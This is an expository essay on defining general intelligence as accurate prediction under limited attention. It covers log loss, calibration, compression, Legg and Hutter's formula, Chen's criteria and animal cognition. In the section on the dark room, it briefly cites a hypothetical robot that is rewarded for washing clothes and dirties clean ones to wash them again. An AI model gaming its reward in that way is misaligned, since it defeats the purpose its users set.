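# General intelligence as efficient prediction under limited attention, and its use in measuring AI systems

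## What the definition claims and the terms it uses

General intelligence is ability that carries over to many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions, and one family of them is based on prediction. Under these definitions, a system is generally intelligent to the degree that it predicts well across many kinds of situation while it can process only part of the information that reaches it. The system can be a person, an animal or a computer program, whether or not it is conscious or built like a brain.

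Prediction is a broad term here, covering tomorrow's weather, what a blood test would show about a feverish patient, and where a car will go if the driver turns the wheel on ice. A system that can make such predictions has a predictive model, an internal structure from which it derives what it expects to observe. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, allows this structure to be explicit or implicit, learned or evolved, and in one place or spread over a group, as long as it carries distinctions about the world that guide action.

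The definition requires prediction "across many kinds of situation", which excludes specialised systems. A printed tide table, for example, accurately predicts the time of high water at one harbour but nothing else, so it is not at all general.

The clause about limited information is harder to interpret because it can be read in two ways. It can state a condition that any definition fit for real systems should assume, since every real system meets more information than it can process. Or it can be part of the score, which then measures efficiency, meaning predictive accuracy relative to the resources used. Of two equally accurate systems, the one that used fewer resources would count as more intelligent. These readings can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. Suppose that one program forecasts slightly better than another but uses a thousand times the electricity. The first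 program is more intelligent if the limit is only a condition, but probably less intelligent if the limit is part of the score.

Some theorists measure capability and efficiency separately. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as expected performance over a range of goals and environments, and defines a separate "efficient" version that adjusts this performance for the computing effort used. Djordjevic distinguishes how widely a system succeeds from how much useful information it gains per unit of energy, because a trained system that has stopped learning gains no further information. Its learning efficiency is therefore zero, but it may still be highly capable.

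The definition has no standard text and combines two lines of thought. The first treats intelligence as accurate prediction. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens explore this view for living things, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews it and quotes Gamez, who points out that many intelligence tests require people to give the next item in a series. The second treats limited resources as essential to intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence by how a system adapts when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, by contrast, define it as success at goals across many environments and set no limit on computation. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces both people's errors and their versatility to the same limited computational resources.

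A few writers come close to combining prediction with limited attention. Rosa (2016), founder of the AI company GoodAI, reasons in the blog post *What is Intelligence?* that an agent always has fewer resources than its environment, so it must model only the relevant parts and direct its attention to them. Rosa treats forecasting as one of several abilities that such a model makes possible. Djordjevic, also a company founder, comes closer still. His one-sentence definition describes a capacity, under bounded resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction across a range of environments. But it also includes control and robustness, and he holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient, because a system that perfectly tracks irrelevant fluctuations is not intelligent on his account. The plain prediction definition is therefore best treated as a composite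 of two ideas, and an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the other.

The composite definition includes a limit on attention, which could exclude systems that a definition without one would admit. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) adopts as a working definition the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". A program that searched exhaustively and took a century over each answer could qualify. Bakshi addresses scarcity separately, by requiring that a generally intelligent system allocate its resources selectively.

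### Three senses of attention

Limited attention means that a system can process only part of the available information and must select which part. The idea comes from psychology, where Donald Broadbent argued in 1958 that a nervous system behaves to some extent like a single communication channel with a limited capacity. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) explains that in his scheme, an early stage takes in many stimuli automatically, a later stage can handle only a few, and attention is the bottleneck between them. Other psychologists think of attention as a continuous resource, which *Working Memory and Attention* describes as something the mind can split among tasks. In this view, a task goes faster or more accurately the more of the resource it gets.

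Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, reduces attention to the flexible control of limited computational resources. She describes a type of experiment that isolates it well. People keep their eyes on a central point while a cue indicates where a striped patch will probably flash, and they then report which way the stripes run. They do worse when the patch appears somewhere else. Their eyes have not moved and the image can be identical, so the difference must come from how the brain processes its input.

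Researchers disagree about whether a fixed capacity explains such results. González de la Torre and colleagues report that laboratory studies have found no upper limit on processing, only interference between tasks that overlap in time. They also repeat an older objection that describing attention as a limited resource merely renames what needs explaining. On the rival view, people select what to attend to because they need to act coherently. For example, a person cannot look in two directions at once, however much their brain could process. The prediction definition is compatible with either account because it requires only that a system select. A numerical score for "attention capacity" would be harder to defend, since there may be no fixed capacity to measure.

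Engineers use "attention" more broadly. In the doctoral thesis *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Helgason (2013) uses it to mean the management of a system's mental resources, arguing that everyday environments supply vastly more information than any known intelligence can process in real time. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012) extends it to any allocation of resources in a cognitive task, and notes that even simple problem solvers try to divide their effort well among competing hypotheses. In this sense, the limit on attention is a budget of the time, computation, memory, energy or data that a system may use. Such a budget is convenient because it can be measured in units such as seconds or joules. But a program can stay within its budget without selecting anything, for instance by treating every input equally crudely.

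Transformer attention is a different concept with the same name. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) describes the weight as how much the network copies one token to another, and cautions that nobody originally designed these models as models of human language processing.

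A transformer's attention weights favor some tokens over others, but not because its capacity is scarce. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls the operation "near-lossless attention", because the keys and values of the entire history remain available at every step. The store of keys and values grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length, as *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) notes. A text ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. State-space models, a rival kind of network, compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size and lose detail as a result. They are closer than transformers to the limited-capacity system Broadbent described, even though they don't use transformer attention.

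The meaning of "attention" therefore needs checking each time the word appears. Laboratory tests in which people or AI systems must find a target among distractors use the psychologist's sense, selection. Researchers who write formulas for predictive intelligence, try them on small programs or measure how well language models predict text use a resource budget, if they impose a limit. Benchmarks that record the cost of an answer also treat attention as a budget. Philosophers use both senses. Entrants in forecasting contests choose what to read, but their score depends only on the probability they arrive at. Transformer attention is a mechanism in many of the systems being tested, and its presence is not evidence that a system selects well.

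### Log loss and calibration

A common score for comparing predictors that give probabilities is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the actual outcome and one bit if it gave that outcome a probability of one half. Each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

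In this invented example, three people forecast whether it will rain on each of four days. The bold forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 on three days and 0.1 on the other. The cautious forecaster gives it 0.7 on three days and 0.3 on the other. The third person flips a coin, which amounts to giving 0.5 every day.

| Forecaster | Loss on the three good days | Loss on the bad day | Total in bits |
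|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.46 | 3.32 | 3.78 |
| Cautious | 1.54 | 1.74 | 3.28 |
| Coin-flipper | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The bold and cautious forecasters favored the correct outcome equally often, so a count of correct answers would give a tie. Log loss ranks the cautious one higher because the bold one's single confident mistake outweighed its advantage on the three days it was right. The penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses infinitely many bits.

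The bold forecaster's trouble is poor calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The favoured outcome came up three times in four, or 75% of the time, against a stated 90%. The cautious forecaster's 70% was nearer. Had either said 0.75 every day, the total would have been 3.25 bits, the lowest available to someone who leaned the same way each day with constant confidence. (Nobody should judge calibration on four days in practice; it takes a long run of forecasts.)

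Log loss also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 75% has an expected loss of 0.81 bits if they report 75% and 0.94 bits if they report 90%. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and loses one bit every day. To do better, they would have to know something about the particular day.

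### What selection adds

An agent must take in information to know something about the particular day, so limited attention affects its score. In a second invented example, an agent faces two equally likely outcomes and has time to read only one of two signals. One signal is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If the agent reads the better signal and states its probability honestly, its expected loss is 0.47 bits. If it reads the worse one, its expected loss is 0.97 bits, only slightly less than the one bit it would lose by reading nothing. An agent that picked a signal at random would lose 0.72 bits on average.

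If the two signals err independently, an agent that reads both expects to lose 0.46 bits, only about a hundredth of a bit less than one that reads just the better signal. Good selection therefore gives nearly all the available accuracy with half the reading, which is why selection and efficiency tend to appear together in this literature. Trusting the weak signal too much is a worse mistake than choosing to read it. An agent that treats the 60% signal as though it were right 90% of the time expects to lose 1.42 bits, more than it would lose by reading neither signal.

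The agent in the example already knows how reliable each signal is, but a real agent has to learn this, which is the hard part. A source worth attending to in one situation may be worthless in the next, so an agent that always consults the same source will appear intelligent only where that source is good. Generality therefore depends on selecting sources to suit the situation.

Selection applies to memory as well as to reading. Djordjevic gives an example in which agents receive two binary digits, one that determines the right action and one that is noise. One agent stores only the digit that matters, while another memorises all four combinations. Both are right every time in training. Over 1,000 environments with varying amounts of noise, the first agent gets a perfect score of 1.00 and the second gets 0.54. Djordjevic fixed by hand what each agent stores, so the result illustrates his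 idea without testing it, but it does show how a system can store more information and predict less well outside the cases it was trained on.

### Compression and benchmarks

The advantage of the simple rule has a counterpart in the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. No general method can compute this length, so researchers estimate it with ordinary compression programs. The compressed size gives an upper limit, but it can't rule out a shorter description.

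Prediction and compression are nearly the same task. Given a predictor, a coding method can assign about −log₂ p bits to an outcome of probability p, so that expected events get short codes and surprising ones get long codes. The length of the compressed record is then within a bit or two of the total log loss. A plain record of rain or no rain over four days takes 4 bits, and the cautious forecaster's probabilities correspond to 3.28. Rounding would cancel the gain over four days, but over a million days the code would save a good deal of space. The receiver needs the same predictor to decode the message, so the total length should include the predictor as well as the code. By that measure, a program that has memorised the data compresses nothing, even though it predicts the data perfectly.

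Most published comparisons of AI systems use benchmark-based measures rather than bits or compression. These measures score performance on a fixed collection of tasks, often alongside human scores. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills and offers this definition as a foundation for new benchmarks. In their 2026 Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. They propose to test each faculty with tasks that developers have not seen, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of those people the system outperforms.

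That plan treats attention as one of ten faculties, alongside memory and reasoning. The prediction definition treats it as a constraint on memory and reasoning, so a system could not offset poor attention with a high score on another faculty. The scoring also differs, because a benchmark that marks answers only right or wrong would give the bold and the cautious forecaster the same grade. But such a benchmark can include tasks like repairing a program, where the useful result is a program that runs, not a probability.

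## The philosophical case for intelligence as accurate prediction

The philosophical case for treating intelligence as prediction starts with animals. Tjøstheim and Stephens object that Legg and Hutter's definition, success at goals across many environments, leaves out how a living thing succeeds. They propose that intelligence in nature is, approximately, accurate prediction. General intelligence, they add, is approximately the ability to detach a prediction from the context in which an animal learned it and apply it in another, and to try out changes in the mind and compare the results. They do not try to account for IQ scores, and they accept that prediction does not cover everything people mean by intelligence.

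Their background theory is predictive processing, which the philosopher Jakob Hohwy developed in detail. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual input. It can do this by changing the prediction or by changing the world. Someone who expects a warm room and walks into a cold one can stop expecting warmth or turn on the heating. Predictive processing is a hypothesis about brains, whereas the prediction view of intelligence is a proposal about what to count as intelligent.

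### Why animals need to predict

One argument is that animals need to predict because their senses, nerves and muscles take time to work. An animal stays alive by keeping its temperature, energy and water within bounds. If its surroundings change faster than it can sense, decide and move, an animal that only reacts is always acting on old information. Tjøstheim and Stephens borrow an example from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. If the shell takes four seconds and the aircraft flies at 150 metres a second, a gunner who aims at the aircraft's current position misses by 600 metres. A lion chasing an antelope has the same problem, since the antelope will have jumped sideways by the time the lion lands.

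Natural selection favours better predictions because they help an animal eat more and avoid injury. Evolution can build in a response when the animal's surroundings stay roughly the same for a lifetime, as it has with birds that shy away from patterns resembling a predator's eyes. But an animal has to learn to predict anything that changes faster than that.

The other argument concerns obstacles, meaning anything that stands between an animal and food, mates or safety. An animal can get past an obstacle by trial and error, but muscles tend to use more energy than the brain cells that could foresee the result. Some obstacles also make predictions, which makes them harder to deal with. A fallen tree stays where it is, so an animal needs only a very rough prediction to jump over it or walk round it. A rival crow can watch where its neighbour hides food and come back later. Predators and prey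 drive each other to improve even further. Prey that moves unpredictably survives, so the predator must predict better or find a strategy that makes the unpredictability matter less, as lions do when they surround antelopes.

A brain also has to help an organism obtain at least as much energy as the brain uses. Bacteria at hydrothermal vents live on plentiful chemicals and face few obstacles, so better prediction would gain them little.

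These arguments show that prediction is useful to animals, but not that intelligence consists of prediction. Long legs also help an antelope survive, and Tjøstheim and Stephens compare the evolution of predictive ability with the evolution of leg length. Unlike long legs, good predictions help with almost any goal. This breadth supports their claim about general intelligence better than their claim about intelligence as such.

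### What counts as accurate

Tjøstheim and Stephens divide accuracy into trueness and precision, two terms from the science of measurement. Trueness is how close the average of a set of measurements is to the correct value, and precision is how close the measurements are to one another. A rifle whose shots all land in the same small patch to the left of the target is precise but not true. For predictions, they interpret trueness as getting the category right and precision as the amount of correct detail. A predator that expects prey at a waterhole makes a true prediction if prey comes. The prediction is more precise if the predator correctly expects an antelope rather than a zebra, and in the morning rather than the afternoon.

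Log loss puts both parts on one scale. Suppose that one of two kinds of prey will arrive in one of four parts of the day, which gives eight possible outcomes. A lion that expects only "prey, at some point" spreads its probability evenly and loses 3 bits whatever happens. A lion that puts 90% on an antelope at dawn and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven outcomes loses 0.15 bits if it is right and 6.13 bits if it is wrong. The detailed prediction has a lower average loss than the vague one only if it comes true more than about 52% of the time.

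### How prediction becomes general

Every prediction starts out tied to a context, because nervous systems link things that happen together. A bird that has learned to find grubs under bark can use the lesson on a rubbish bin only if it ignores the bark and keeps the general pattern that food can be behind something movable. Tjøstheim and Stephens accept that such abstraction reduces precision, since the discarded detail helped to make the original prediction accurate. They argue that it is still worthwhile as long as the general prediction beats a random guess and acting on it uses fewer resources than blind trial and error.

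A hypothetical example shows how a rough rule can do that. A crow faces ten containers, one of which holds food. If it opens them in random order, it opens 5.5 on average before it eats. Now suppose its experience elsewhere suggests that the food is in one of the four containers with loose lids, and that this is right 80% of the time. A crow that tries those four first opens only 3.5 on average. The rule doesn't identify a single container and is sometimes wrong, but it saves an average of two openings per meal. The crow saves energy overall if the brain tissue behind the rule uses less energy than those two openings would.

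Animals in varied surroundings should therefore generalise better, and there is some evidence that they do. Tjøstheim and Stephens cite a comparison in which urban finches did better than rural ones at solving problems and at reversal learning, which means dropping a learned rule when the rewards change. Both groups predict their own surroundings well enough to live in them, so both count as intelligent, but the urban birds' skill is less tied to one setting. The result could also have other explanations, such as that more adaptable birds were more likely to settle in towns.

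Selective attention becomes more important the further ahead an animal plans. An animal that is hungry, thirsty and bored cannot always satisfy all three wants together, and if none of them dominates, it has to select one. A longer plan also has more intermediate goals, and the animal has to pursue each of them while resisting quicker rewards. Attention can also single out one property of an object, such as its size, colour or position, so that the animal can imagine varying it. These are all forms of limited attention in the psychologist's sense, and Tjøstheim and Stephens also assume limits on what an organism can sense and process.

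The imagining happens in working memory, which holds a few items while the mind works on them. Tjøstheim and Stephens compare working memory to a set of virtual limbs. An animal can turn an object over in its mind, compare the result with what it wants, and move only when the two match. Once it has watched one object rotate, it can learn to mentally rotate others, including objects it has never seen move, which makes the operation general.

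The small jumping spider *Portia* shows why this account separates the level of intelligence from its breadth. It hunts other spiders, often in their own webs, where it plucks the threads in different rhythms until it finds one that keeps the resident calm. It can also plan a detour. In one experiment, spiders saw a lure from a raised platform, climbed down to a place where they couldn't see it, and had to choose between two paths. Almost all chose correctly on the first attempt. *Portia*'s brain would fit on the head of a pin, and there is no evidence that it relies much on learning. Tjøstheim and Stephens conclude that it is highly intelligent for a spider but not very general. In their view, varied surroundings push a species much further towards generality than difficult prey alone.

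### What a body contributes

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens extend the account by giving more weight to action. They argue that an animal predicts in order to control its situation, so a prediction is only as good as its fit with the environment where the animal uses it. This makes intelligence relative to an environment, since the same predictive machinery could serve an animal well in one and badly in another.

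Rats in a Y-shaped maze show how prediction saves effort. A rat new to the maze runs down both arms. Once it knows the layout, it pauses at the fork, and cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire as though the rat were already moving. The rat appears to try the routes in its head before running down one of them.

Before an animal can act on an abstract prediction, it must make the prediction specific again, a step that Poth and colleagues call re-concretisation. For example, New Caledonian crows, which use tools to reach hidden food, have bent a wire into a hook when they had no ready-made tool, and to do so they had to apply a general pattern to a particular piece of wire. Poth and colleagues argue that AI systems abstract well but re-concretise badly, because training averages over many examples and the systems lack continuous feedback from a body.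 They cite an image classifier that seemed to detect animals but had learned to detect the blurred backgrounds common in animal photographs. They also contrast a ballet dancer learning salsa, who can draw on a trained sense of balance, with a language model that can only describe the steps.

The classifier's failure to generalise is weak evidence that it needed a body. More varied photographs might have corrected the mistake, and Poth and colleagues recommend varied training data to protect against bad generalisation. They also describe AI systems as giving an output and then going inert. That fits an image classifier better than a program that runs code, reads the error message and tries again. Such a program gets feedback from an environment, though not through a body. Poth and colleagues report no experiment on whether that kind of feedback is enough.

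### Six definitions and four criteria

The evolutionary case concerns living things, so it cannot settle whether prediction is the best yardstick for comparing people with machines. Joseph Chen takes up that question in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap faced similar confusion over the word "probability". He held that a definition of a loose everyday concept is neither right nor wrong, only more or less satisfactory, and he judged definitions by four criteria:

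- **Similarity to ordinary use:** the definition should fit most cases in which people already use the word. It can depart from some, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.
- **Exactness:** its terms should have one clear meaning.
- **Fruitfulness:** it should help researchers to find general laws. Chen looks at whether they can test it affordably and whether the results carry over to real life.
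- **Simplicity:** it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Chen applies these criteria to six definitions and holds that a good definition should not fail badly on any criterion. The table summarizes his verdicts, which he gives in words rather than scores.

| Intelligence as | Similarity to ordinary use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Poor: leaves out infants and animals | Mostly good | High for people, doubtful for AI | Worse than it looks |
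| Solving complex problems | Mixed: narrow skill can score highly | Poor: "complex" has no fixed meaning | Weak for very able systems | Very good |
| Maximising reward | Poor: can favour short-sighted choices | Mixed: "reward" differs for people and AI | Weak for comparing people with AI | Very good |
| Adapting to an environment | Poor: lets in viruses | Potentially high | Weak: nobody can test every environment | Very good |
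| Learning efficiency | Poor: ranks children above adults | Mixed: people and AI learn differently | Satisfactory overall | Weak: needs many assumptions |
| Accurate prediction | Its main weakness | Mixed | High | Excellent |

Prediction scores well on fruitfulness because a researcher can easily check it by asking a person or a program for a prediction and waiting to see what happens. It meets the standard of exactness less clearly, because people often predict in relative terms, such as a better harvest than last year's, while programs usually give numbers. People also choose what to predict, whereas a program's target is usually set in advance. Asking people for probabilities would remove much of the first difference, but not the second.

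Chen's verdict on fruitfulness is too generous, because he assumes that a system will predict as accurately in real situations as it does in similar tests. But one of his examples against the problem-solving definition is a lending program that performs extremely well on the kinds of customer it has seen before and little better than chance on others. Deciding whether a customer will repay a loan is a prediction, so the example counts equally against the prediction definition. A test of either definition has to cover many kinds of situation, including some that were not in the system's training.

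### The umbrella

If intelligence is predictive accuracy, two people who both predict rain are equally intelligent, even if only one of them takes an umbrella. Chen regards this as a serious mismatch with how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". He therefore redefines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.

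The hypothesis divides prediction into two types. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger. Someone planning a journey, for instance, draws on what they know, reasons about what would happen, and revises the plan as new information arrives. Reactive prediction begins with a stimulus, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. It relies on recognising a pattern and leaves no time for revision. Chen would test spontaneous prediction with generous time limits. For reactive prediction, he would allow little time and accept only the first answer.

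The ability to benefit, which he calls gainability, consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be. He imagines two people who both foresee a large olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves the oil presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Their forecasts are the same, but he counts the second as more intelligent. To measure both abilities, he suggests a simulated world in which a person or an AI system has to dry laundry. The examiner asks when to hang it out and when to bring it in, then checks how wet it is at the end. He doesn't report running this test.

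A defender of the plain definition can answer the umbrella case without adding anything to the definition. Suppose both people put the chance of rain at 70%, and carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of 1 unit. If getting wet is a nuisance of 5 units for the first person, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected nuisance of 3.5 units, so they should take it. If getting wet is a nuisance of only 1 unit for the second person, the expected nuisance is 0.7 units, so they should leave it. The two people differ in how much they mind getting wet, and neither has shown less intelligence.

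The reply fails for someone who expects rain, hates getting wet and still leaves the umbrella behind. They may not have foreseen getting wet, in which case they predicted badly. But they may have foreseen it and lacked the self-control to go back for the umbrella, or never thought of taking one. Tjøstheim and Stephens list self-control, motivation and creativity among the things prediction does not fully cover, so on their account the definition is incomplete here.

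Chen's reply widens the definition, and the wider version has the same problem that he raises against the problem-solving definition. He points out that a person inside a powerful robot could solve more problems than the same person outside it without being more intelligent. Similarly, someone with money to reserve the oil presses can benefit more from a harvest forecast than someone with no money. A simulation could make the comparison fairer by giving everyone the same starting resources. Chen also says that someone who predicts poorly but thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accuracy. Scoring prediction and decision-making separately would avoid this difficulty and show which of the two a system was bad at.

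### A system that only forecasts

A weather-forecasting system predicts well, but most people would not call it intelligent. The extended definition excludes it because the system gains nothing from its forecasts. The plain definition of general intelligence also excludes it, because it predicts only the weather. The second reason leaves the plain definition unchanged, but allows that the system may have a narrow kind of intelligence.

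Breadth does not dispose of every such case. Imagine a program that forecasts storms, illnesses, elections and the effects of new laws better than anyone, but only when someone asks, and that never acts on its forecasts. The plain definition makes it generally intelligent, while Chen's does not. The disagreement is over whether intelligence is an ability or the successful use of one. Ordinary speech gives some support to the first view, since people call a brilliant but idle person intelligent. (A giant table of stored answers raises a separate difficulty, about resources.)

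Chen concludes that the AI systems now in commercial use don't meet his requirement for intelligence, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. He offers no test results for this. A program that plans several steps, tries one and revises the plan does at least part of what he calls spontaneous prediction. He could object that the program started planning because a user asked it to, but people also do a good deal of their planning because an employer asked them to.

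### The dark room

Some versions of predictive processing cannot easily explain why organisms do anything. If an organism's basic aim is to minimise surprise, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Surprise in this theory is the same quantity as log loss. An agent that sits in the dark and predicts more darkness with certainty has a log loss of zero, which is better than any honest weather forecaster can expect to achieve.

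Chen discusses the problem as an objection to defining intelligence by reward, including the version that counts less surprise as more reward. That version draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which living things keep themselves in states they can predict. In Chen's example with ordinary rewards, a robot rewarded for washing clothes might dirty the clean ones to wash them again.

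One reply comes from biology. Poth and colleagues treat the set points of an animal's body, such as its normal temperature, as predictions. An animal in a dark room soon gets hungry, so its condition departs from the predicted one and it has to leave the room to reduce the error. Tjøstheim and Stephens suggest that animals also have set points for information and novelty, which would make them leave even when well fed. This may explain the behaviour, but it stretches the word "prediction". A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 degrees is working properly, even though its setting would be five degrees out as a forecast. The setting is a goal, so this reply widens the definition to include goals while calling them predictions.

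A better reply is that the definition ranks systems by how well they can predict, whether or not they try to avoid surprises. People do not become more intelligent by shutting themselves in a dark room, just as chess players do not improve by choosing weaker opponents. The definition also requires accurate prediction across many kinds of situation, and a dark room is only one. This reply works provided that someone other than the system chooses the situations, because a test that let systems pick their own questions and scored only their log loss would reward the dark-room strategy.

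### Prediction without explanation

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, defines intelligence as efficiency in creating explanatory knowledge, meaning accounts of how things work that involve unseen mechanisms, have survived criticism, and support conclusions about what would happen if something changed. He distinguishes intelligence from competence, which is the ability to use such knowledge. By these definitions, many modern AI systems have high competence but low intelligence.

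His main argument against learning from observation alone is that different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations. In an invented example, a barometer reads low on half of all days, and a storm follows 90% of the low readings and 10% of the others. One forecaster believes that a low needle causes storms. Another believes that falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. While they only watch, both give the same probabilities and have an expected loss of 0.47 bits a day. Then someone starts pushing the needle down by hand on days picked at random. On those days, the first forecaster still gives a storm a 90% chance, while the second ignores the needle and gives it 50%. Storms follow half the time, so the first forecaster's average loss is 1.74 bits a day and the second's is 1 bit.

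Readings from the untouched barometer could not have shown which forecaster was right, however many were taken. Thomas adds that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, cannot solve the problem. It changes how much weight each hypothesis gets but doesn't supply the causal assumptions needed to predict an intervention's effects.

The obvious reply is to include the pushed needle among the situations that a system has to predict. Answering "What will happen if I do this?" requires a prediction, and the definition does not limit a system to watching. The animals that Tjøstheim and Stephens describe learn by acting. This reply keeps the definition but makes it harder to test, because passive forecasts alone would miss part of what the definition covers.

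Thomas also argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to invent new hypotheses, with new variables and mechanisms. A pocket calculator contains knowledge but can never do this. He thinks language models resemble the calculator in one respect, because a model's design fixes the range of predictors that training can produce. But that range can be enormous, and a model can state a new hypothesis in words without any change to its design, so the comparison does not settle whether it can invent one.

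In addition, he draws on an argument by the philosophers Karl Popper and David Miller that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, they split the change in probability into two terms:

P(H given E) − P(H) = [P(H and E) × P(not E) / P(E)] − P(H and not E)

The first term comes from the overlap between the hypothesis and the evidence, and the second can only reduce the total. Let H be "storms on both Saturday and Sunday" and E be "a storm on Saturday". If each day has an independent 50% chance of a storm, Saturday's storm raises the probability of H from 25% to 50%. The whole rise comes from the half of H that has already happened, and a storm on Sunday is no more likely than before. But real storms often come in runs, in which case Saturday's storm makes Sunday's more likely. The equation still holds in that case, so it gives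 no reason to doubt that past weather can be evidence about future weather. Thomas acknowledges some other Bayesian replies to this argument and says that the problem about interventions remains even if they succeed.

A good new explanation should eventually improve predictions, at least about interventions and unfamiliar situations, so a varied enough test would detect its effects. But suppose two systems make identical predictions everywhere, and one worked out its explanations while the other absorbed them in training. Anyone who thinks the first is more intelligent for that reason has rejected the prediction definition for something like Thomas's.

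### Consciousness and moral status

The prediction definition does not require consciousness, because an examiner can score a system's predictions without knowing whether it has any experiences. Chen's requirement of benefit does not obviously require feelings either. A chess program rates some positions above others, although there is no evidence that it feels anything. Chen leaves the relation between intelligence and consciousness open. A finding that a system is or is not generally intelligent would therefore not settle whether it can suffer or whether anyone has moral duties towards it.

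## Whether limited resources belong in the definition

A definition of intelligence can ignore resources altogether, as Legg and Hutter's does in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They distilled earlier experts' definitions into one, success at goals across many environments, and gave a formula that scores any person, animal or program by it.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

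The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
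- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58.

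The weighting favours agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it beats random choice in almost every environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a real system's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes a practical approximation that also takes computing resources into account.

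The formula measures reward, so better prediction raises an agent's score only where it helps the agent earn reward. In an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, an agent that predicts nothing correctly still gets the maximum score.

It also penalizes the use of one resource, experience. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct answer in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that is right in every round earns 1 in total, but one that gets the first three rounds wrong can earn at most 1/8. The definition does not penalize computation. The environment waits for the agent's action, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move can score as well as one that answers at once.

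### Wang's reply and Goertzel's ratio

Legg and Hutter discuss several definitions that mention limited resources and judge the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible system has limited resources, a definition doesn't need to say so. If the limits are not fundamental, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human, and argue that people would not consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They still consider efficiency a central goal of AI research, but treat it as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation.

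Pei Wang, whose definition requires a system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, replies in his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He accepts that every theory leaves out details, but argues that a theory must not leave out a defining feature of its subject. "Insufficient" is also a stronger condition than "limited". All computers have limited memory and speed, but programmers mostly give them tasks for which they have enough of both. If a program needs three seconds to solve a problem, its user gets nothing after two seconds and nothing extra after seven. When a disk is full, a person decides what to delete. Under Wang's definition, an intelligent system has to deal with such shortages itself, while new goals arrive at unpredictable times with their own deadlines.

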